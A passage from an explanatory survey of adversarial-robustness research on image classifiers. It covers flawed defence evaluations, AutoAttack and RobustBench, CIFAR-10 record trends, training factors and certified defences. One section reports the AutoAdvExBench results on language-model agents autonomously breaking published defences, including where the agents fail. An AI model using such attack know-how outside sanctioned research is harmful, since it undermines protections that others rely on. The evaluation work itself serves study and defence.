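The one-character break worked on a revised release. Carlini argues that this release cannot be the code behind the published results, because the paper reports 93% accuracy under an attack that leaves the release at 100%. The one-line change disproved the published claim. The drop from 92% to 5% compares clean accuracy with accuracy under attack, and an ordinary undefended network would show a similar drop.

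The failure of peer review in this case is hard to explain away. Sabre reported 92.66% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image grey. On one dataset of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% with one. GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it a published evaluation checklist and an image of the paper and directed it to particular results. Sabre's authors had also used ME-Net as a baseline although they knew it had been broken.

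They replied that Sabre filters noisier inputs more strongly, which would explain the higher accuracy under attack. They said they had used "adaptive attacks" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. Carlini answered that hundreds of papers already present defences that withstand a fixed list of attacks. He added that the same conference had accepted another defence with a flawed evaluation the year before, and he suspected that reviewers prefer a claim of near-perfect robustness to one of a small gain.

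The pattern seems to have continued in more recent work. One of the compression defences in *Keep It Real* failed in 2025. In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* described the field as a persistent cycle of proposed defences and adaptive attacks that break them. It listed adversarial training and certified defences as the exceptions, both with serious limitations.

### Can AI agents do the re-testing?

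Re-testing takes skilled people a long time, and they get little credit for it. According to the *AutoAdvExBench* preprint (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), academics typically do not regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to break many at once. If software could do the re-testing, the backlog of untested defences would matter much less. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but Tramèr and Carlini later helped to build *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can carry out such attacks. An agent here is a language model that can run code, read the results and try again.

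To assemble the benchmark, they started from nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted over ten years to a large public archive of scientific preprints. The search narrowed as follows:

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Nearly all papers in the archive | 612,495 |
| A simple text classifier picks out adversarial machine learning | just over 10,000 |
| GPT-4o picks out possible defences | 1,652 |
| People confirm defences that have public code and differ from one another | 211 |
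| The code runs after a few hours of work | 46 |

The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, because some proposed several defences and other researchers had re-implemented some of them. About four in five of the 211 were excluded at the last step, mostly because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. Outsiders would struggle to check the excluded papers, though the benchmark's creators stress that exclusion does not make a paper wrong.

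AutoAdvExBench also includes 24 defences from a Google self-study course, whose code is clean and easy to analyse. For each defence, the agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

At ICML in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4, the best single model they name, broke 30% of the real defences and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%, although the two scored 79% and 75% on the exercises. Performance on the exercises' tidy code was therefore a poor predictor of performance on real research code.

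In the March 2025 preprint, the best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran the defence in 31 of the 51 real implementations. It then obtained a usable gradient on 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and extended the attack to PGD on 11. Of its 40 failures, 20 came at the first stage, before it could test robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

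Software did break some real defences without human help, which contradicts the 2020 claim if it is read literally. But the claim was about tailoring an attack to each defence. Fixed tools such as AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks from 2020, had already automated part of the testing, whereas an agent that reads the code and changes its approach is attempting the tailoring itself. In the preprint, the models could not yet do this. When a gradient existed but following it did not produce a working attack, the best agent never found the right fix, and giving the models a published attack on the same defence helped little.

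Agents broke 21% of the real defences in the March preprint, and the best combination broke 37% in July 2025. The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the published figures date from early to mid-2025. Much stronger models have appeared since. The figures also measure what agents can do, so a defence that an agent fails to break has not survived a serious re-test. According to the preprint, a successful attack on one of its implementations does not prove that the original defence fails either, because the setup may differ from the defence at its best.

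### What the selection does to the failure rate

The re-evaluations cover a few dozen defences out of a very large literature. The *AutoAdvExBench* preprint counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. The studies it cites for this count do not include the ICLR 2018 study, which adds seven more, for a total of around forty. The preprint's search found 1,652 papers that might propose a defence, though some are false positives.

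Suppose 1,000 papers propose a defence, and of the 42 defences that have been tested, 40 failed and two held. If nothing is known about the other 958, the failure rate could be anywhere from 4% to 99.8%. Any narrower estimate requires an argument that the tested defences resemble the untested ones.

Even a random sample of thirteen would leave some doubt, because all thirteen would fail about 5% of the time if 79% of all defences were unsound. The thirteen from 2020 were not random, and the way re-testers choose defences probably pushes the measured failure rate up. A researcher who attacks a defence and fails has little to publish. Researchers are also drawn to defences with suspicious results, such as Sabre. Carlini co-wrote all three of the main studies, so the record depends heavily on one person's skill and on his idea of what counts as a break.

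The preference for variety may matter more than any of these. *AutoAdvExBench* mentions dozens of variants of adversarial training that change how the model is trained but make no difference to an attacker. A study that takes one example of each idea will include at most a few of them. If a literature contained 13 unusual defences that all failed and 26 variants of adversarial training that all roughly held, a sample of the unusual ideas would show a failure rate of 100%, while a count of all the papers would show 33%. People who say that "most defences failed" rarely specify which kind of rate they mean.

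Other factors lower the measured failure rate. The three main studies drew largely on work from leading conferences, and papers that had not passed such review were probably tested less carefully. Re-testers also need code, and authors who share working code may well be more careful. Tramèr and colleagues picked several defences because they looked strong, including ME-Net, whose authors had tested it fairly thoroughly. A defence that survives a re-test can also fall to a better attack later.

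A leading conference filters out careless work, but if Carlini is right about reviewers, it also favours extraordinary claims, which are more likely to be false.

The 2017 and 2018 studies chose defences by rules that did not depend on how weak a defence looked, which is the strongest reply to the charge of cherry-picking. Together they found that 17 of 19 defences failed, a result that would be unlikely if most published defences were sound. Experts could be expected to break a new defence from those years that offered neither a proof nor a form of adversarial training.

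The failure rate for the literature as a whole is unknown. A random sample of defence papers, re-tested by people with no stake in the result, would give a much better estimate. Only 46 of 211 implementations ran after a few hours' work, so most of the effort would go into getting old code to run.

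## Robustness measured on a common benchmark

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. This was the closest anyone had come to a broad re-test of the literature. AutoAttack then became the standard test for the RobustBench leaderboard, which lets readers compare models from different years.

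### Four attacks with fixed settings

AutoAttack begins with two versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. Each starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far. In a run of 100 steps, the first check comes after step 22, so it halves the step size then if 16 or fewer of those steps raised the loss.

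One version follows the standard loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident. The other follows a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid this, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class and z_w the highest score among the wrong classes, while z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither the prediction nor this loss, but it widens the gap between the top two classes from 4 to 400, which makes the computed gradient of the standard loss zero. One CIFAR-10 model from 2019 kept 79.67% accuracy when the attack used the standard loss and 41.16% when it used DLR. AutoAttack uses a variant of DLR that targets up to nine wrong classes in turn.

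Of the other two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction, and Square Attack tries up to 5,000 random changes without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This variety matters because each attack can fail badly on its own. One model kept 89% accuracy under PGD with the standard loss but fell to 0% with the DLR loss. FAB found no adversarial examples against k-Winners-Take-All, while Square Attack reduced its accuracy from 79% to 20%.

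AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, so an author cannot weaken the test by choosing a poor step size or too few steps. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

### How far the published scores fell

Of the 49 models without randomness, 48 scored lower than their papers had reported. Thirteen lost more than 10 percentage points, and eight of those lost more than 30. The remaining model scored 0.03 points higher than reported, but its original evaluation had used an attack with 180 restarts that took far more computation. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences, averaging the gradient over 20 draws. All nine scores were lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

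Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at a budget of 8/255, 16 lost less than six points and the other nine lost between 11.5 and 40. A slightly better attack on a sound defence should cause only a small loss, so a large one suggests that the original test had failed.

The large drops in score also changed the ranking, so a history of the field compiled from published scores would have had the wrong model at the top. Adversarial interpolation training, a 2019 method, had the highest reported score of the 25, at 68.7%. Under AutoAttack it scored 36.45%, below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' model.

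Thirteen of the 49 models (27%) lost more than 10 points, a far lower failure rate than in the manual re-tests. Croce and Hein included many variants of adversarial training, which the manual studies mostly left out, and their fixed attack misses some weaknesses that an adaptive one would find. Their sample was also biased, because several authors did not reply or could not supply a model or code.

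Mądry and colleagues' model is the best-tested case. Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy under attack at 47% in 2018, and AutoAttack lowered this by only three points. Researchers routinely try new attacks on this model, and Croce and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best two results on it differed by 0.03 points. Much stronger attacks within the same budget may exist, but many researchers have tried and failed to find them.

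### What RobustBench leaves out

RobustBench accepts only models that AutoAttack can test reliably. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence:

- Models whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, for example because they round their input.
- Models that behave randomly. They may classify an image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so robust accuracy needs a different definition.
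- Models that run an optimisation loop while classifying.

RobustBench's rules exclude defences that disrupt the gradient, such as thermometer encoding and random resizing, each of which needs an attack of its own. Croce and colleagues argue that, without a proof of robustness, such defences often do little more than mask the gradient. They concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax them if reliable standard tests appear. Until then, RobustBench gives little information about how often the excluded defences fail.

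AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even permitted models, so it prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks finish, which is a sign of gradient masking. The k-Winners-Take-All model triggered this warning. Its published robust accuracy was 52.4%, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced that to 7.40%. RobustBench shows the AutoAttack score beside the lowest verified score, which it calls the best known robust accuracy.

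### The CIFAR-10 record since 2018

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) set the current record, which it rounds to 74%. The table below tracks the record at 8/255, using the best known scores on RobustBench as of 2 April 2026. TRADES is a training loss that balances clean and robust accuracy, and the other entries are named after the teams that trained the models. "Extra images" means real images from outside CIFAR-10.

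| Date | Model | Robust accuracy | Extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | 44.04% | no |
| June 2019 | TRADES | 53.08% | no |
| December 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | yes |
| October 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 65.87% | yes |
| March 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 66.56% | yes |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | no |
| July 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | no |
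| April 2026 | no higher verified score | 73.71% | no |

The TRADES score is for a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, which makes the test very slightly easier.

The record rose about four times as fast before October 2020 as after it:

(65.87 − 44.04) / 2.5 years ≈ 8.7 points a year

(73.71 − 65.87) / 3.75 years ≈ 2.1 points a year

The exact ratio between the earlier and later rates depends on the dates chosen. Mądry and colleagues first released their paper in June 2017, and counting from then lowers the earlier rate to about 6.6 points a year. Splitting the series at October 2020 also makes the later period look slower, because a large gain came just before that date. Splitting it at December 2019 gives about 10 points a year before and 3 after. With any of these choices, the record rose more slowly in the later period.

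There is little evidence for 2025 and 2026. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' model as first on RobustBench. Including the time without a new record up to April 2026 lowers the rate of improvement since October 2020 to 1.4 points a year. But the newest entries on the April 2026 leaderboard date from 2024, so researchers may simply have stopped submitting models. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported 74.97% under AutoAttack. Their model is not on the leaderboard, and they measured the score themselves. If that score is accurate, the rate from October 2020 to early 2025 is again about 2.1 points a year.

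### Did progress really slow?

The table mixes two kinds of training. The records from December 2019 to March 2021 used extra real images, while the later ones did not. Among models without such images, the best score in October 2020 was only 57.14%, so the comparison looks quite different:

(57.14 − 44.04) / 2.5 years ≈ 5.2 points a year

(73.71 − 57.14) / 3.75 years ≈ 4.4 points a year

By this measure, progress hardly slowed before mid-2024. But the recent models were trained on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images, which RobustBench does not count as extra data. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) charts another series of results and attributes the gains to training methods, image augmentation and network design. That series rises from 57.20% in October 2020 to 61.10% about two years later, which is less than two points a year. Whether progress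 slowed therefore depends heavily on whether training on synthetic images counts as part of the same line of work.

A ceiling on robust accuracy could also make steady progress look slow, because each point is harder to gain when few are left. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. The overall record closed about 23% of the remaining gap to that ceiling per year before October 2020 and about 10% per year from then to July 2024, so a 90% ceiling explains only part of the slowdown. To explain all of it on this measure, the ceiling would have to be about 75%, barely above the score Wu and colleagues report. For models without extra real images, the share of the gap closed per year rose from about 13% to 17%.

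These are yearly gains, which would mean something different if the number of papers or amount of computing had grown quickly over the same period.

### The bottom of the 2020 table

In late 2020, RobustBench listed 45 defended models. The best had 65.87% robust accuracy, and the four worst did little or no better than an undefended network:

| Defence | Published | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
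|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold regularization | preprint, March 2020 | 90.84% | 1.35% |
| Restricting the hidden space | ICCV 2019 | 89.16% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian adversarially regularized networks | ICLR 2020 | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| ClusTR | preprint, June 2020 | 91.03% | 0.00% |
| No defence | – | 94.78% | 0.00% |

Two of these had passed peer review at leading conferences, with claimed robust accuracies of 32.32% and 15.5%. ClusTR appeared only four months before the model at the top of the table. The best published defences were therefore improving quickly while other new ones offered no protection.

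Of the 45 models, 16 scored below Mądry and colleagues' 2018 model, although all 16 were newer. Some had other goals, such as faster training, so a low score does not always mean that the method failed. By April 2026 the leaderboard had grown to 98 defended models, and only three of the 53 additions scored below the 2018 model. Defences may have improved, but the test may also have changed which models people submit. Teams can download AutoAttack for free and test their own models first, and a team whose model scores 1% has little reason to submit it.

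### Where AutoAttack overestimates robustness

When everyone uses the same test, researchers are more likely to produce designs that happen to defeat it. Partly for this reason, Croce and colleagues ask for adaptive attacks on the listed models, which have already led to the removal of two false records.

One was a 2021 model that added a block based on differential equations to an existing adversarially trained network. Its AutoAttack score was 71.28%, which would have been the record until 2024. Adversarial examples made on the original network, without the block, reduced it to 64.20%. The other was MeanSparse, an operator inserted into a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal values. Added to Bartoldson and colleagues' model, it raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%. PGD with BPDA then lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the model without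 the operator. Adaptive attacks also eliminated MeanSparse's entire apparent gain on Peng and colleagues' model and on a model for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. *VanillaBench* still lists 75.28% as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 because it uses the AutoAttack column.

Such errors are more likely near the top of a ranking, since a model can get there by being robust or by having its robustness overestimated. The series of record scores is probably more reliable than these cases suggest. Gowal, Rebuffi and their colleagues tested their adversarially trained models with an additional attack, which lowered the AutoAttack scores by at most 0.13 points. The large errors came from components added to such models afterwards.

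### One dataset and one kind of change

CIFAR-10 is a small and easy dataset by current standards. On CIFAR-100, with images of the same size and the same perturbation budget, the best known robust accuracy in April 2026 was 42.66%, from a 2023 model. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tend to have higher robust accuracy on other image collections with the same ten classes. However, the CIFAR-10 percentages are a poor guide to how close harder tasks are to being solved.

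The series also covers only changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. In a small test, Croce and colleagues ran four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Carmon and colleagues' model did worse on the foggy images than another that scored ten points lower under AutoAttack. Robustness to one kind of change can therefore come with weakness to another, although adversarial training helps on average across the standard set of image corruptions.

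The series also omits clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images classified correctly, so it understates progress. Clean accuracy was 87.14% for Mądry and colleagues' model and 93.68% for Bartoldson and colleagues' model, so errors on unaltered images fell by about half while robust accuracy rose. Robust models still have lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which *VanillaBench* lists at 99.5%. The ten models with the highest AutoAttack scores average 5.85 points less.

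## Controlled experiments on where the gains came from

Most record-setting entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard changed several things at once, such as the training loss, the network, the training settings and the training data, so the scores alone can't show which change raised them. Several groups ran experiments that varied these factors separately. Most of the gains they could trace came from training practice, data and computing power, and fairly little came from new defensive methods.

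### Stopping at the right moment

Extra passes through the training images (epochs) rarely harm an ordinary classifier, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that they harm an adversarially trained one. When they repeated Mądry and colleagues' training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD peaked at 56.8%, shortly after a scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment). By the end of training it had dropped to 48.6%, even though the network was still improving on attacked versions of its training images. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, further training reduced a published model's accuracy under attack from 37.3% to 14.5%.

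The remedy is early stopping, or keeping the weights from the best point in training. Early stopping had already contributed, without being advertised, to the 56.6% accuracy under PGD that made TRADES look like a substantial algorithmic advance. The TRADES code stopped training one epoch after the learning rate dropped. When Rice and colleagues let it run to the end, accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% against the same type of attack that the TRADES paper had used. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains from new algorithms.

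The researchers had used the test images to choose when to stop training, which gives a method an unfair advantage. To measure the effect, they trained a smaller network and chose the stopping point with 1,000 held-out training images instead. This lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. On the same network, they tried two penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images, all standard remedies for overfitting. None beat early stopping by more than 0.4 points. Combining early stopping with training on additional unlabelled images, however, raised accuracy from about 53% to 59.8%.

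### One overlooked setting

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings used in 21 versions of adversarial training. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300, and the number of images per weight update ranged from 32 to 256. The versions also used three values of weight decay, which discourages overfitting by pulling every weight slightly towards zero at each update.

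Pang and colleagues then trained one network with each of the three weight decay values and kept everything else the same. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.43% with a weight decay of 0.0001, 48.72% with 0.0002 and 52.19% with 0.0005. Thirteen of the 21 papers had used one of the two lower values. Clean accuracy stayed between 85.9% and 86.1%, so a researcher who tuned weight decay on unaltered images would have seen no reason to change it.

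They ran the same test on TRADES with the same network:

| Training method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

When both methods use the same setting, TRADES beats the baseline by 2.2 points at one value and 1.6 at the other. A researcher who tuned TRADES but left the baseline at the lower value would report a gain of 5.1 points. One who tuned only the baseline would report that TRADES was 1.3 points worse.

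Rice and colleagues' comparison probably made roughly the opposite mistake. According to Pang and colleagues, the TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues trained with 0.0005. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 models and gave both methods early stopping and the same weight decay. They found TRADES 1.1 points ahead and explicitly disagreed with Rice and colleagues. So TRADES helps, but by much less than its published lead over Mądry and colleagues' model suggested.

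An untuned baseline can therefore make a useless method look good, and poor settings can hide the benefit of a useful one. Random variation between training runs matters less, since Gowal and colleagues trained one network ten times with identical settings and found a spread of only ±0.23 points. A one-point gain is well outside that spread, but it is small compared with the effect of a single setting that many papers barely discussed.

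Many other settings had little effect. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training changed the AutoAttack score by less than half a point, but switching to Adam, a popular method for updating weights, lowered it by 4.5 points. Pang and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets.

### More images

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, started from the idea that a robust model should give the same answer for an image and slightly altered copies of it, and that teaching a model to do this shouldn't require labels. CIFAR-10 is a small labelled subset of a collection of 80 million images, so similar unlabelled images were available.

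"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" (Carmon et al., 2019) used a classifier to pick the 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images that looked most like the ten CIFAR-10 classes, excluding any close to the test images. A network trained without adversarial examples guessed a label for each image, and a new network was then trained with TRADES on both the real and guessed labels. The new network's accuracy was 62.5% under the strongest attack tested, compared with 55.4% for the original TRADES model. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%.

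A second experiment isolated the value of the labels. SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, has 73,000 core training images and 531,000 extra labelled ones. With a budget of 4/255, training on the core set alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images with guessed labels gave 86.0%, and adding them with their true labels gave 86.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from the images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), written independently at about the same time, similarly reports that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

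The extra images did not make a network robust without a defence. When Carmon and colleagues used them in ordinary training, the network reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy.

Gowal and colleagues later measured the effect of extra images on a much larger network, with 267 million weights. Its accuracy was 65.87% with extra images and 57.14% without. They also used different learning-rate schedules, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. On a smaller network, extra images raised accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41%. The run with extra images lasted twice as many epochs, but doubling the epochs without extra images slightly lowered accuracy, so longer training doesn't explain the gain.

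The choice of images mattered as well. Increasing the number of extra images from 200,000 to 500,000 added 1.8 points, but using a million gave slightly worse results than using 500,000. Gowal and colleagues added the images that best matched CIFAR-10 first, so the later ones were less relevant.

From 2021, researchers got around the shortage of training images by using image generators to make more. Bartoldson and colleagues describe how these synthetic datasets grew to 50 million images, and how better generators raised robustness further. In 2023 Wang and colleagues used such images to reach 70.69% robust accuracy, about 13.6 points higher than a network of the same size had scored three years earlier (57.14%). The gain therefore didn't come from a larger network, though the images may not account for all of it because other training details had also changed.

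### A formula for what more computing would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether this growth could continue until the problem was solved. They trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic images. Seven generator settings produced image sets of different quality, with Fréchet inception distances (FID) from 1.65 to 35.54. FID is a statistical distance between generated and real images, where zero is perfect.

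Their main formula for the loss can be written as:

L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

B′ = B · (1 + FID)^p  and  E′ = E · (1 + FID)^q

L is a test loss that combines performance on clean and attacked images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects E′, the floor. Poor images make each additional image less useful and also raise the floor. The fitted floor was 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76, and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images. A more complicated formula put the floor for perfect images at 0.52.

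The formula predicted well the losses for two sets of images that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. It also implied that Wang and colleagues' network was too large for the computing power used to train it, and that a smaller one trained on more images would do better. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with a network of 79 million weights, less than a third of the size, and the same amount of computing power. It got 71.59%, nearly a percentage point more than the larger network.

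Under the formula, the best way to use more computing is to increase the size of the network and the number of images at about the same rate. With 100 times the computing, the best network would be about 9 times as large and would train on about 11 times as many images. The record 73.71% model was trained this way. Its training data mixed real CIFAR-10 images with 300 million different synthetic images, some used more than once. Training took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, largely because adversarial training needs about nine times as much computing per update as ordinary training.

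The forecast for further growth is poor. The predicted ceiling near 90% applies even with unlimited perfect images, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024.

Both predictions are shaky, especially the second. The estimate of 10³⁰ extends a curve almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the record model, so a small error in a fitted exponent would change it enormously. The 90% ceiling depends on a conversion from loss to accuracy and on the floor, which nobody has come close to reaching. All the networks were also wide residual networks. Wu and colleagues reported 74.97% in 2025 with a different type of network, but that is too far below 90% to test the ceiling. The forecast is best read as a strong argument that this recipe won't reach human accuracy with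 any practical amount of compute, though a better training algorithm would need a new curve.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A ceiling below 100% could be caused by a flaw in the formula or in the test. For example, if an attack within the 8/255 limit changes an image of a blurry horse so that people would call it a different animal, a model that gives the same answer as they do is scored as wrong.

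Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether the 2,629 attacked test images that their record model got wrong still matched their original labels. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 each assigned every image to one of the ten classes, with low or high confidence. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the full test set of 10,000. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the record model. In the rest, they could not make out a clear object of the labelled class.

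The figure of about a tenth comes from a different calculation, which assumes that people would read all the other 7,371 images correctly. Their average accuracy on the attacked test set would then be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues treat the two results as supporting each other.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The attack altered these images to fool one network with 73.71% robust accuracy, whereas the ceiling is for a far better network facing attacks designed against it, so there is no obvious reason for the two percentages to match. Nobody tested the assumption about the 7,371 images, and any mistakes on them would lower the human score. But the same three people averaged under 90% on the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, so the attack didn't cause all their errors, and some CIFAR-10 images are hard to recognize at 32 by 32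 pixels.

The sample of images is large, but three readers from the team that proposed the ceiling are too few to establish a percentage. The total also depends on how strict the rule for validity is. If four readers guessed at random among ten classes, at least two would pick the original label about 5% of the time, so a few unreadable images would pass as valid.

The study makes a good case that some attacked images no longer fit their labels. It is otherwise hard to explain why several people and the network chose the same wrong class for some of them. So 100% is the wrong target for the benchmark, and the remaining gap is smaller than it appears. Excluding the 727 images raises the record model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Settling whether the true share of such images is 4% or 12% would require labels from many more people with no stake in the answer.

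### How much came from new defences

We can use these experiments to infer what probably caused each rise in the record. The fourth row compares models trained without extra real images, to isolate the effect of synthetic images.

| Change in the best score | Robust accuracy | Likely source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues to TRADES | 44.04% to 53.08% | Mostly training practice: plain adversarial training with better settings reaches 52.19% |
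| TRADES to Carmon and colleagues | 53.08% to 59.53% | Mostly 500,000 unlabelled images |
| Carmon and colleagues to Gowal and colleagues | 59.53% to 65.87% | About half from a larger network, half from better training and images |
| Gowal and colleagues to Wang and colleagues | 57.14% to 70.69% | Mostly synthetic images, with the same network size |
| Wang and colleagues to Bartoldson and colleagues | 70.69% to 73.71% | More images and computing, better balanced |

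The division is rough because gains from different sources don't add up exactly. Still, the best-known new training loss of the period contributed only one or two points of a nearly thirty-point rise. In Gowal and colleagues' tests, averaging a network's weights over the course of training, a standard technique from ordinary deep learning, contributed about as much.

The field made real progress beyond learning to use more resources. Every gain in the table depends on adversarial training, which was a new defensive idea, and the 0% result shows how little data achieves without it. It also wasn't obvious in 2018 that unlabelled images would help so much. Carmon and colleagues proposed a reason, tested it with proper controls and got a result that a second group found independently. The methods that later set records all built on extra or synthetic images. The field also discovered that adversarially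 trained networks overfit.

The experiments cast much more doubt on the many papers that proposed a variant of adversarial training and reported a gain of a few points. Some of those variants may work. But when authors tuned their own method and took the baseline from an older paper, the reported gain could easily have come from the tuning, and readers had no way to tell. Rice and colleagues and Pang and colleagues found this out by carefully retraining the old method, which anyone with the same code could have done a year or two earlier.

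## What proofs and explanatory theory added

Better training practice, more data and more computing power raised the CIFAR-10 record, but a better attack could still lower every score on the leaderboard. Some researchers tried to prove that their models were robust, and others tried to explain why ordinary models are not. Most of this work set no records, but much of it has held up better than the typical defence.

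### Proofs in place of failed attacks

The proof behind a certified defence covers every attack that changes a given image by no more than a stated amount, including attacks nobody has invented yet, so a re-tester cannot refute it by searching harder for attacks. The claim can still be wrong if the proof or the code contains an error, and it doesn't cover larger changes.

In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), Wong and Kolter considered all the class scores that an attacker could produce by changing an image within the budget. For a deep network this set has a complicated shape, so finding its worst point exactly is slow. They enclosed it in a larger convex set (one without dents or holes), whose worst point is much easier to find. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the larger set, it also has the highest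 score for every image the attacker can make.

If the correct class leads by 3 points on the original image and by 0.5 at the worst point of the larger set, the image is certified. If the lead at that point is −0.5, the image is not certified, even though the worst image an attacker could make might leave a lead of 0.2. The method can therefore fail to certify a safe image but never certifies an unsafe one. Wong and Kolter also used it as a detector that flags every adversarial example in the test set, though it also raises some false alarms.

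Raghunathan and colleagues published a related method in 2018. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that both teams paired a way of certifying networks with a way of training them. Training networks to suit such proofs can limit what they learn. Cohen and colleagues cite a later paper by Wong's team which found that its training often drove many of a network's weights to exactly zero. None of these methods had worked on networks large enough for ImageNet.

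### Certifying a majority vote under noise

Cohen and colleagues got around the size limit by treating the network as a black box. Their method, randomised smoothing, adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common class:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + noise) = c )

Here f is the original network, and the noise in each pixel value has standard deviation σ. If the top class has probability at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, the smoothed prediction stays the same for any change shorter than

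R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. In practice, Cohen and colleagues give all the other classes together the remaining probability, 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and a top-class probability of 0.99:

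R = 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58

R is a straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values (on a scale from 0 to 1).

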